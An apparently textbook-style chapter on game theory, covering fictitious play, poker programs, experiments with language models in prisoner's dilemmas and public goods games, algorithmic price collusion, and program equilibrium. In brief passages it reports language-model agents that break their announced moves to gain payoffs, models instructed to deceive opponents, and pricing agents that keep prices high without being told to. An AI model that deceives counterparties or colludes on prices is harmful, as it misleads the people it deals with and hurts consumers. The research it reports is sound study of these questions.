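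The guarantee applies to the players' average strategies. Their round-to-round strategies can cycle forever, even in zero-sum games, so a program that learns this way has to play its average strategy, not its latest one. Convergence can also be slow. Daskalakis and Pan showed that in a game with n options, the error of fictitious play can shrink as slowly as t^(−1/n) after t rounds if ties are broken in an unhelpful way. With ten options, halving the error could take about a thousand times as many rounds.

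Poker programs have used this guarantee. They played against themselves billions of times and tracked their regret separately for each situation that could arise in a hand. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per hand from their program, which is too little to distinguish the program from a perfect strategy in a lifetime of play.

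### Beyond two players

The guarantee does not extend to zero-sum games with three players. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern noticed in 1944 that any game becomes zero-sum if we add a player who makes no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other players' total. Adding such a player to Shapley's game makes it a three-player zero-sum game, and fictitious play still cycles.

In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. It had learned by a similar kind of self-play, but no theorem implied that it would come close to an equilibrium, and the evidence that it played well was its results against the professionals. An equilibrium strategy would not have protected it from losing either, because with several opponents a player can lose when two of them change their play or when the players' strategies come from different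 equilibria.

Even two-player zero-sum games lose some of their advantages when the players choose numbers, such as the settings of a neural network, and their payoffs depend on those numbers in complicated ways. Researchers then often look for a local equilibrium, in which no small change to a player's own numbers brings an immediate gain. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) constructs a zero-sum game in which each player picks three numbers between 0 and 1 and the payoffs are only quadratic. Its local equilibria are a six-sided loop and one separate point, which creates the same problem as the disc and its rim. No continuous learning rule can leave all of these equilibria in place and reliably draw every starting point to them. The theorem does not cover rules that use randomness or that head for one chosen equilibrium.

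Some researchers now propose replacing equilibrium with the learning process itself as the solution to a game. Biggar and colleagues would define the meaning of a game as where play ends up, from each possible starting point, if successful strategies steadily displace the others. In Shapley's game, almost every starting point would lead to the cycle through the six winning combinations. The group conjectures that a computer could always find where play ends up quickly, but has not proved it.

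## Language models as players: does Nash equilibrium predict what AI agents do?

The poker programs came close to equilibrium because their designers trained them on the game they had to play. Researchers usually test large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, without such training. They describe a game and its payoffs in a prompt, and the model replies with a move. Companies now use these models as agents that buy goods and negotiate for people, so it matters whether Nash equilibrium predicts their choices.

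### Twenty-five models and 38 games

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, for a total of 51,906 trials. Most games lasted ten rounds. Each prompt gave the payoffs, the number of rounds and every earlier move, and labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F.

Ten of the games measure cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games, in which players pay into a shared fund that benefits everyone. Across these games, OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano made the cooperative choice 1.5% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 made it 71.5%. These rates only roughly measure distance from equilibrium. In one of the ten, the El Farol bar game, going out is better than staying home only if fewer than 60% of the players go, so either choice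 can be a best response.

The two models also faced different opponents. GPT-5 Nano was one of 16 mostly cheaper models that played one another as well as scripted strategies such as tit-for-tat. Opus 4.6 and eight other leading models played only the scripts, once each. The difference in opponents can't explain much of the gap, though, because GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time when its opponent had just cooperated, compared with 93% for Opus 4.6.

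### Three ways to end a ten-round game

The models differed most clearly in the last round.

| Share of cooperative choices | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 79% | 56% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 66% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 Nano defected throughout, as equilibrium predicts for the prisoner's dilemma. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases up to round nine and never in round ten. Experienced people show a similar but less sharp drop. Opus 4.6 did not change its play at the end. It cooperated after 93% of its opponents' cooperative moves and 4.5% of their defections, which is close to tit-for-tat, so the 57% probably reflects how many of the scripted opponents were still cooperating.

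Affonso suggests that Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, since their written reasoning mentions fairness even in the last round, but accepts that they may simply not apply backward induction to these games. Affonso's description of the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders that play something like grim trigger is less convincing. They almost never cooperated right after an opponent defected, but neither does a tit-for-tat player. To tell the two strategies apart, we would need to know what the models did after an opponent defected and then returned to cooperating.

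The equilibrium strategy did not earn the most here. The table gives total payoffs over ten rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma for simplified versions of the three patterns, each played against four of the scripts.

| Scripted opponent | Tit-for-tat to the end | Tit-for-tat, but defect in round 10 | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30 | 32 | 50 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 32 | 14 |
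| Grim trigger | 30 | 32 | 14 |
| Always defects | 9 | 9 | 10 |

If the four scripts are equally common, the averages are 24.75, 26.25 and 22. Always defecting does best only against the two scripts that ignore the other player's moves, and against constant defectors it gains just one point.

A second experiment gave a different result for Google's model. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models played 20 rounds against a scripted partner in a game presented as investing in projects. They learned whether the partner had a cooperative or competitive reputation and saw a picture of its face after each round. When the partner was generous, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated in the last round and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was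 bad, it cooperated more when the partner's expressions were friendly. The last-round defection that looked like a fixed habit in Affonso's data therefore seems to depend on how the researchers set up the game.

De Melo and colleagues also tested whether the models could recognise a dominant choice by changing the payoffs so that cooperating was better whatever the partner did. The three newer models then cooperated every time, including with partners who exploited them. In the prisoner's dilemma, they had cooperated with such partners only 18% of the time. An older generation of models (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) chose the dominant option only about 60% of the time. An inability to compare payoffs is therefore unlikely to explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in the last round.

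### Games where the models agree

In competitive and coordination games, the 25 models behaved much more alike. Affonso measured this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. It was only 0.06 for how often the models coordinated, which ranged from 62% to 85%, and 0.11 for a measure of how many steps ahead they reasoned. Affonso also reports that play came close to theory in several games. The models showed heads about half the time in matching pennies, and in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, they followed the dominant strategy of bidding what an item was worth to them.

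Similar behaviour, or even a match with the equilibrium frequencies, does not show that models are playing the equilibrium. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had pairs of open models, which anyone can download and inspect, play matching pennies for 50 rounds. The larger models chose each side about half the time, but they did so by alternating. One player built a lead of as much as 64 points, and the other never adjusted. An equilibrium player randomises so that no opponent can exploit it in this way.

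### Playing against a copy

Developers have since replaced the models in Affonso's test with newer ones. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested two later models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, along with 11 smaller open ones. The models played each game once, without communicating. The prompt told each model to maximise its own reward and said that the other player was running the same model.

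A score of 0 is the players' joint payoff in the worst symmetric equilibrium, and a score of 1 is the best joint payoff possible. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types and about 0.5 in the prisoner's dilemma, where any score above 0 means at least one player cooperated.

These departures may come from reasoning about playing a copy, rather than from mistakes or kindness. If two copies are certain to make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, they can only get 3 each or 1 each, so a player who reasons this way will cooperate. The Nash condition instead holds the other player's move fixed. A defender can reply that this is still right, because each copy chooses separately and neither choice causes the other. For predicting behavior, it matters only that some models act as if the choices were linked when told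 they are playing a copy.

Identical players are at a disadvantage in games where they need to choose different options. Several of the smaller models scored below −0.5 in these games, where −1 is the worst possible outcome. Most of them also fell below the equilibrium score when they played in teams and had three options each. Sinishaw and colleagues did not run the two later models in teams because of the cost.

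### The words "Cooperate" and "Defect"

Affonso used neutral labels, but many experiments call the options by their usual names. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos showed how much these labels matter by changing the prompt of a prisoner's dilemma step by step. Four open models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families each played 50 rounds against a copy of itself and answered without writing out any reasoning.

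| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the prisoner's dilemma, options "Cooperate" and "Defect" | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Doesn't name the game, same options | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| As above, every payoff doubled and raised by 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Options called "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models cooperated in every round of the named game, although its prompt said that mutual defection was the equilibrium. Rescaling the payoffs made little difference, but replacing the two words ended the constant cooperation. The smallest model played the equilibrium only when the prompt named the game, so it was apparently drawing on what people write about the prisoner's dilemma rather than working out its move from the payoffs.

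The famous games appear often in models' training data, so the researchers also generated 48 new two-player games with random payoffs and neutral labels. They counted how often the players' choice frequencies came within 0.1 of an exact equilibrium. Qwen 72B did so in 42% of the games, Qwen 32B in 17%, Llama 8B in 8% and Llama 70B in none. No model came that close in any of the 12 games that have only a mixed equilibrium. The three larger models also did not cooperate consistently in the six new games with the structure of a social dilemma, where their cooperation rates ranged from 0% to 39%.

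The researchers also examined three of the models layer by layer to see which move each layer would favour if the calculation stopped there. In Llama 8B, the early layers favoured defection, but near the end the probability of cooperation rose to 95% before the last layer cut it to 39%. In Llama 70B, the probability rose to 97% and ended at 82%. With neutral labels, Llama 8B showed no late rise. By adjusting a single pattern of activity in Llama 8B, the researchers could move its choice anywhere from certain defection to 93% cooperation. But when they repeated the search with new prompts, they found a different pattern that had almost no effect on the choice, so it is unclear how general this mechanism is.

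These are older models, and the result holds for answers without reasoning. When Llama 70B wrote out its reasoning first, it defected almost every time, and the two Qwen models cooperated much less. Even so, earlier studies that used the familiar words may have measured a reaction to those words.

Language models can also play differently when the prompt is in another language or when the payoffs are scaled up or down, though scaling doesn't change the equilibria. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10, in English and in Vietnamese, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Cooperation changed with the size of the payoffs, and the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. Responding to scale is not necessarily irrational, since quantal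 response equilibrium predicts that people do so, but a response to the language of the prompt is harder to fit into any solution concept.

### Reasoning and free-riding

Since reasoning moved Llama 70B to equilibrium play, we might expect models trained to reason at length to play the equilibrium more often. Some early ones did. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to contribute to a fund, which grew by 60% and was then shared equally. With all seven in one group, a copy got back only about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed, so contributing nothing was the equilibrium. In each round, the copies could also choose to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another.

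OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed five tokens or fewer 69% of the time, and o1-preview did so 51% of the time. GPT-4o and three other models without reasoning training never did. The reasoning models earned less because they played closer to equilibrium. Copies of o1-mini earned 39.8 tokens each per round, almost exactly what they would have earned if nobody had contributed, while copies of GPT-4o earned 48.1.

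Later results don't support a general rule that reasoning makes models selfish. A successor, o3-mini, free-rode between 0% and 30% of the time, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. Affonso's data allow a cleaner comparison because they include the same models with and without extended reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% of the time with it and 40% without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 27% of the time with it and 29% without it. The three newer models that de Melo and colleagues tested, all of which reason before answering, cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners.

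### Payoffs in the prompt and the aims of the agent

Defenders of equilibrium can make the familiar reply that the numbers in the prompt are not the models' real payoffs. A model trained to be helpful may give weight to the other player's payoff, or may treat the prompt as a request to behave well. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests this reply with a specially designed game.

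Six players start with 40 units each and can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise a catastrophe wipes out all savings with probability p. The fair share is 20 each, which leaves every player with 20 for certain. A player who paid nothing while the others paid 20 would make the group miss the target, and would keep 40 with probability 1 − p. Paying the fair share is therefore an equilibrium only if

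20 ≥ 40(1 − p), which means p ≥ 1/2.

When p is lower, the only equilibrium is for nobody to pay, which is also best for the group. At a risk of one in ten, six players who pay nothing keep 36 each on average, compared with 20 if they all pay their share.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B, each in groups of six copies. Four of the five paid about the fair share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero. Those payments made the payer poorer and helped no one, so concern for others can't explain them.

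The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and never said what a player should aim for, so a model could reasonably have read it as an instruction to pay. But a neutrally worded prompt did not change the results. Telling each model that only its own cash mattered reduced most of the payments at zero risk, but even then only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from low payments at low risk to the fair share at high risk. When asked separately, several models correctly identified which plan paid more on average and changed their answers as the risk rose, but they kept paying about the same amount in the game.

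The defence that the payoffs were wrong is very weak here, because we could write down the payoffs that fit only after watching the models play. We could assign the models payoffs that reward contributing a fair share for its own sake, just as we could assign Llama 70B payoffs that depend on whether an option is called "Cooperate" or "Circle". For these models in this game, assuming that each player contributes an equal share of the target gives a better forecast than the equilibrium for either selfish or generous players.

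### Prices that stay high

Programs that set prices face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Two firms with similar products earn more if both charge a high price, but each gains by undercutting the other. By the folk theorem, high prices can be an equilibrium if each firm would respond to a price cut by cutting its own price. Competition law generally forbids firms to agree to keep prices high, but programs might end up doing so without any agreement.

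The economist Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed in 2020 that quite simple programs can. Theirs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. For each pair of prices s in the previous round and each price a that it could charge next, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of its long-run profit. After earning a profit π and arriving at a new pair of prices s′, it updates the estimate:

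Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the next prices a′, δ is the discount factor and α sets the speed of learning. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate and sometimes tries a random one, more and more rarely. Two such programs, which could not communicate and had no instruction to cooperate, typically ended up with profits 70% to 90% of the way from the one-round equilibrium to the level a monopolist would earn.

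Programs may keep prices high because undercutting would be punished, or because they have failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To find out which, researchers wait until learning has finished, force one program to cut its price for a single round, and then let both continue. Suppose each firm earns 10 a round at the high price, and a firm earns 13 in the round when it cuts its price. If the rival does not react, the firm could cut its price every round and earn 52 over four rounds instead of 40, so the high price was a mistake and not an equilibrium. If the rival cuts its own price and both gradually return to the high price, the first firm might earn 13, 6, 7 and 9, a total of 35, which is less than the 40 from keeping its price high.

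Calvano and colleagues saw the second pattern. The rival cut its price, and both prices then returned to the old level over several rounds, usually leaving the firm that had cut first worse off. Prices also fell towards the competitive level when the programs gave little weight to future profits, as expected if the threat of later punishment keeps prices up. But not all high prices of this kind come from punishment. The economist John Asker and two colleagues found that prices could fall close to the competitive level if the programs updated their estimates for every price they might have charged, not just the one they chose.

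Language models can reach high prices much faster. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that agents built on GPT-4 quickly settled on prices above the competitive level in simulated markets, although their instructions didn't mention colluding. Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference to the prices. The agents also wrote plans between rounds, and Fish and colleagues traced part of the effect to passages about the risk of starting a price war. This is weaker evidence than the response to a forced price cut, because what a model writes may not be what determines its price.

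### Modelling agents that people can replace

Anyone using game theory to predict what AI agents will do should not assume that the agents' aims match the payoffs in the prompt. A simple check is to offer an agent an option that costs it money and helps nobody, as the collective-risk game does at zero risk. Another is to rename or reorder the options and see whether the agent's choices change, which would mean that something other than the payoffs is driving them.

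A forecast based on one version of a model may also fail for the next. Against the same kind of scripted opponents in Affonso's data, GPT-5.3 cooperated 23% of the time and GPT-5.4 48%, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36%. Among the cheaper models, the rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 6% for GPT-5 Mini. A company that upgraded the model behind its purchasing agent could therefore find that the agent negotiates very differently.

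Behaviour also depends on the partner and the game. The larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos studied cooperated in every round with one another, but every pairing with Llama 8B ended in mutual defection. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents announced their moves before making them. Claude Opus 4.6 always made the move it had announced in one game, but made a different one 62% of the time in another. In a game where five diners split the bill, the equilibrium is for all of them to order the expensive dish. There, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick each departed from their announcements more than 96% of the time. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish and earned the equilibrium payoff of 2, while the Llama agents announced the expensive dish, ordered the cheap one and earned almost 3. In groups that mixed models, some models earned more than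 others from the first round to the tenth.

One way to keep the equilibrium concept is to apply it to the people who write the prompts. In Zhu (2025), *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, each player chooses a prompt, a fixed language model turns it into a move, and an equilibrium is a pair of prompts that neither player wants to change alone. Such an equilibrium always exists if the number of prompts is finite and the players may randomise, by the same theorem as in ordinary games. It can differ from the usual equilibrium because a player may have no prompt that produces the best move. For example, suppose the available prompts make a model cooperate 90%, 60% or 20% of the time in a prisoner's dilemma. Both players choose the 20% prompt, and each earns 1.56 on average instead of the 1 they would earn if both always defected. To make the prediction, someone must still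 measure how the model responds to each prompt, and measure it again when the model changes.

Equilibrium is most useful here for checking whether an agent could exploit an arrangement. Copies of a model that always cooperates earn 30 each in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, and no weakness is visible when they play each other. But the arrangement is not an equilibrium, because an agent that replaced one copy, cooperated until round ten and then defected would earn 32 and leave its partner with 27. De Melo and colleagues make the same point about real models, since someone who knows which model they face can time a defection to exploit it. A designer who looks for such openings can often close them before anyone uses them, in this case by ending the game at random so that no agent knows which round is the last.

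## Programs that can read each other's code: cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma

Language models playing against each other usually can't see how the other will choose, but ordinary computer programs can if each receives the other's source code, which determines everything it does. Mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played only once, even though there are no later rounds in which to punish defection.

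### Submitting a program instead of a move

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a program. A computer gives each program the text of the other, runs both, and plays the moves they produce. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, so no player can gain by changing only their own program.

Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both cooperate and each player gets 3. If Column submits any other program, Row's program defects and Column gets at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium. According to Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, McAfee and Howard each described such a program in the 1980s.

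Defecting no longer dominates, because a program that reads yours can respond to a change in it. In the ordinary game, the other player's move stays the same when yours changes, so defecting always earns more than cooperating. Against a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, another copy earns 3 and a program that always defects earns 1.

Anatol Rapoport argued in the 1960s that players who reason alike should cooperate. His argument is also stronger here, because one player's choice of program actually affects the other's move.

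The players must run the programs they show. If Row could show the exact-copy program and then run one that always defects, the players would be playing the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. A submitted program is a commitment, like the incumbent's spare capacity in the entry game.

### A different game with many equilibria

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs. The players can get any payoffs that they could produce by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, as long as nobody gets less than the minmax payoff. They all submit the same text, which specifies each player's strategy and a punishment for any player whose text differs.

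For example, the text could have Column cooperate while Row tosses a coin to decide. Row then averages 4 and Column 1.5, and Column accepts this because any other program would bring at most 1. If the game also has the move "punish" from the twice-played prisoner's dilemma, an equilibrium can even give Row 5 and Column 0, because Row's program punishes any departure by Column, which leaves Column with −2 or less. The threat would be empty if a person made it, since a person in Row's place would do better to defect than to punish, but a program carries it out automatically.

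Program equilibrium applies Nash's concept to a different game, in which the players choose programs and reveal them, so it neither refutes the concept nor makes cooperation an equilibrium of the original game. In the new game, it is also an equilibrium for both players to submit programs that always defect, because nobody can get more than 1 against such a program. A player deciding which program to submit faces the same problem of too many equilibria as in a repeated game with no known end.

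### Cooperating on proof

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch points out that an irrelevant change to one of two exact-copy programs, such as an added comment, makes both defect. Players who want to cooperate would therefore have to agree on every character beforehand. They could have their programs accept a list of other texts, but someone would have to write that list.

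Barasz and colleagues propose a program that responds to what the other program does, regardless of how that program is written. It looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version, which we can call the proof-seeking program, that stops after checking every possible proof of up to k characters.

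The outcome is not obvious when two of these programs meet. Row's program cooperates only if it can prove that Column's will, which depends on whether Column's can prove that Row's will, and so on. No proof of limited length could contain an endless chain, so both programs' searches for a proof seem bound to fail. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what the programs would do, and around 95% predicted that they would defect.

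In fact both cooperate if k is large enough. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Anyone who reads the two programs can see that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows, leaving aside the limit on length:

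1. Let Ψ be the sentence "If Ψ is provable, then both programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard method for constructing sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. The proof system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable. Combining this with Ψ gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, they find it and cooperate. So if Ψ is provable, both cooperate. But this is just what Ψ states, so we have proved Ψ.
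4. Since Ψ is provable, it follows from Ψ that both programs cooperate. This completes a proof of finite length, which both programs can find.

The endless chain never arises because no step has to trace one program's search inside the other's. Critch's 2016 paper proves a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

The outcome depends on which move a proof triggers, although mutual defection may seem just as consistent as mutual cooperation because two programs that find no proof both defect. A more trusting program cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. By the same argument with the moves exchanged, two trusting programs defect against each other.

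Critch and colleagues could not prove what happens when a proof-seeking program meets a trusting one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They built a proof system that treats the two moves symmetrically. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. The proof-seeking program never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and the trusting program cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues wrote the theory in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of those lines.

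The table gives the payoff to the player who submits the program on the left, when k is large.

| | Other always cooperates | Other always defects | Other is proof-seeking | Other is trusting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| **Always defect** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Proof-seeking** | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **Trusting** | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

No program can get more than 3 against a proof-seeking program, because a proof-seeking program never cooperates with one that defects against it. Two proof-seeking programs are therefore in equilibrium. They don't need the same text, and Barasz and colleagues show that they can even be written in different programming languages.

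The proof-seeking program gets only 3 against a program that always cooperates, when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore propose a stricter program, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. The stricter program cooperates with copies of itself and with the proof-seeking program, and it exploits programs that always cooperate.

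But no program is best against every opponent. One program in the study by Duclaux and colleagues cooperates only with programs that cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. The proof-seeking program gets 3 against it, and the stricter program gets 1.

### Running the other program

A program can also find out what the other will do by running it. If both do this, neither finishes, because each run starts another. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) avoids the problem with a program that cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the other program on its own text and copies its move. Each run has a chance ε of ending the chain, so if ε is 0.05, the chain averages 20 programs.

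The program resembles tit-for-tat, with 1 − ε as the discount factor. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two such programs are in equilibrium if 1 − ε is at least 2/3, the same threshold as for two tit-for-tat players. With three players, each run would start up to two more and the process might never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, so that every simulation ends after the same number of steps.

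### Programs written by language models

For years few people could write programs that made good use of an opponent's code. Glass (2026) reports in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that entrants in a 2013 tournament received each other's source code, but the top three programs ignored it and played at random. Glass also considers it hopeless in practice to prove things about an arbitrary program that an adversary wrote. Language models offer another approach, because they can judge what code does without proving it.

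In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well language models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. They asked models whether each of 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini answered correctly 88% of the time with comments and revealing class names removed, and 84% with all names replaced by meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that randomise. Newer models would probably score higher.

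The researchers then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play each other. Some copies were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pair played ten matches, and after each match both copies could read the other's code and rewrite their own. The researchers repeated this ten times for each pairing. The copies told not to deceive or exploit anyone lost a moderate number of points to the others.

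This is weak evidence about program equilibrium, because each match was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The programs could cooperate by responding to earlier moves, and they increasingly did. They inspected each other's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, and they became simpler, often variants of tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat programs that don't read code are not in equilibrium, because either player would gain by defecting in round ten.

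Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the outcomes as approximate program equilibria. They calculated how a population would change if the more successful types of instruction spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could take over and persist. In a second game, about collecting coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always won. The calculation covers only three types of instruction, so it can't rule out that some other program would do better.

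In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), o4-mini repeatedly rewrote one player's program to suit the other's. The programs quickly reached the best outcome in three coordination games, but their results were unstable in a harder task in which two players gather food together. The success in the coordination games is weak evidence about the prisoner's dilemma, because the players' interests coincided in those games.

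Glass's experiment comes closer to a single prisoner's dilemma, though the players submit descriptions in plain language instead of code. One player has 60 units. A language model reads both players' texts and applies that player's text to the other's, and the player then either shares the units equally or takes them all. Each player plays both roles. With the payoffs Glass uses, two players who share get 6.87 each and two who take get 4.11 each. If only one shares, the taker gets 7.54 and the sharer 3.43. Each pair is therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, though a player gains little by defecting.

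Nine texts competed, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The one that always took came last, because seven of the other eight took everything from it, and the one that always shared came second to last. The winner shared only with players who would share with it. When two copies of this text meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with it. Löb's theorem resolves this circularity for programs that search for proofs, but here the model simply decided that the copies would share. A model can recognize a cooperative text despite differences in wording that would stop the exact-copy program from cooperating, but it can also misread one.

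### Seeing part of the other program

Players may know something about each other without seeing the whole program. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine language models by telling them how similar the other player was to them. In the ordinary single prisoner's dilemma, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a similarity score, six of the models cooperated steadily more as the score rose, from never at 0% to always at 100%. The rates in between are rough because the experiment collected only ten answers for each question. Cooperation was much harder to achieve with more than two players.

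Whether such cooperation is an equilibrium depends on what a player can change without affecting the score. In Duclaux and colleagues' formal model, each program receives a belief about the other, meaning a probability for each program the other player might have submitted. A player has undetectable deviations if they can always switch to a program that makes any move they want without changing the other player's belief. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria lead to the same outcomes as in the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

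For example, suppose you can test my program on 100 sample opponents before we play. I can write a program that cooperates with all 100 and defects against you, so you learn nothing useful from the tests unless I can't distinguish your program from the samples.

Duclaux and colleagues also computed the equilibria when players choose from a library of eight programs, including the proof-seeking one, and can read each other's programs in full. The players always cooperate in one group of equilibria and always defect in another. In the only other equilibrium, both players randomise, and they both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player submits the proof-seeking program with probability at least 1/9.

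They then reduced the information each program received about the other. Transparency runs from 0, when a signal carries no information about the other program, to 1, when the signal identifies it. A program cooperates if it assigns enough probability to opponents that it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 0.8 and the signals reflected how similarly the programs behaved, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but full cooperation was possible at 0.48. When the required probability was 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough for full cooperation, and when it was 1, full cooperation required full transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the library of programs, but mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of transparency for any library.

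### How readable real AI systems are

The programs in these theorems are a few lines long, whereas a modern AI system is a neural network whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that nobody wrote by hand. Lin and colleagues point out that a network would have to be enormous to take another network's weights as input, and that two networks with very different weights can behave almost identically. Comparing texts is therefore useful only between exact copies. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large network will do.

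Running the other system is more realistic, but it requires a copy, and the leading American developers keep their weights private. Even with the weights, a player would need the other agent's prompt, and often its documents and tools, since these also affect what it does. Two companies using the same open model could show each other their prompts and run both agents, but each would still need assurance that the other would use the prompt it had shown.

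The theory applies most directly when an agent writes a short program and a third party runs it. Cooper and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a shared network where both sides can inspect them. A language model could write a contract that pays a supplier only if the supplier's contract delivers the goods, and another model could read it with fair accuracy. Such a contract covers only the choices written into it, so each agent can still defect in other choices.
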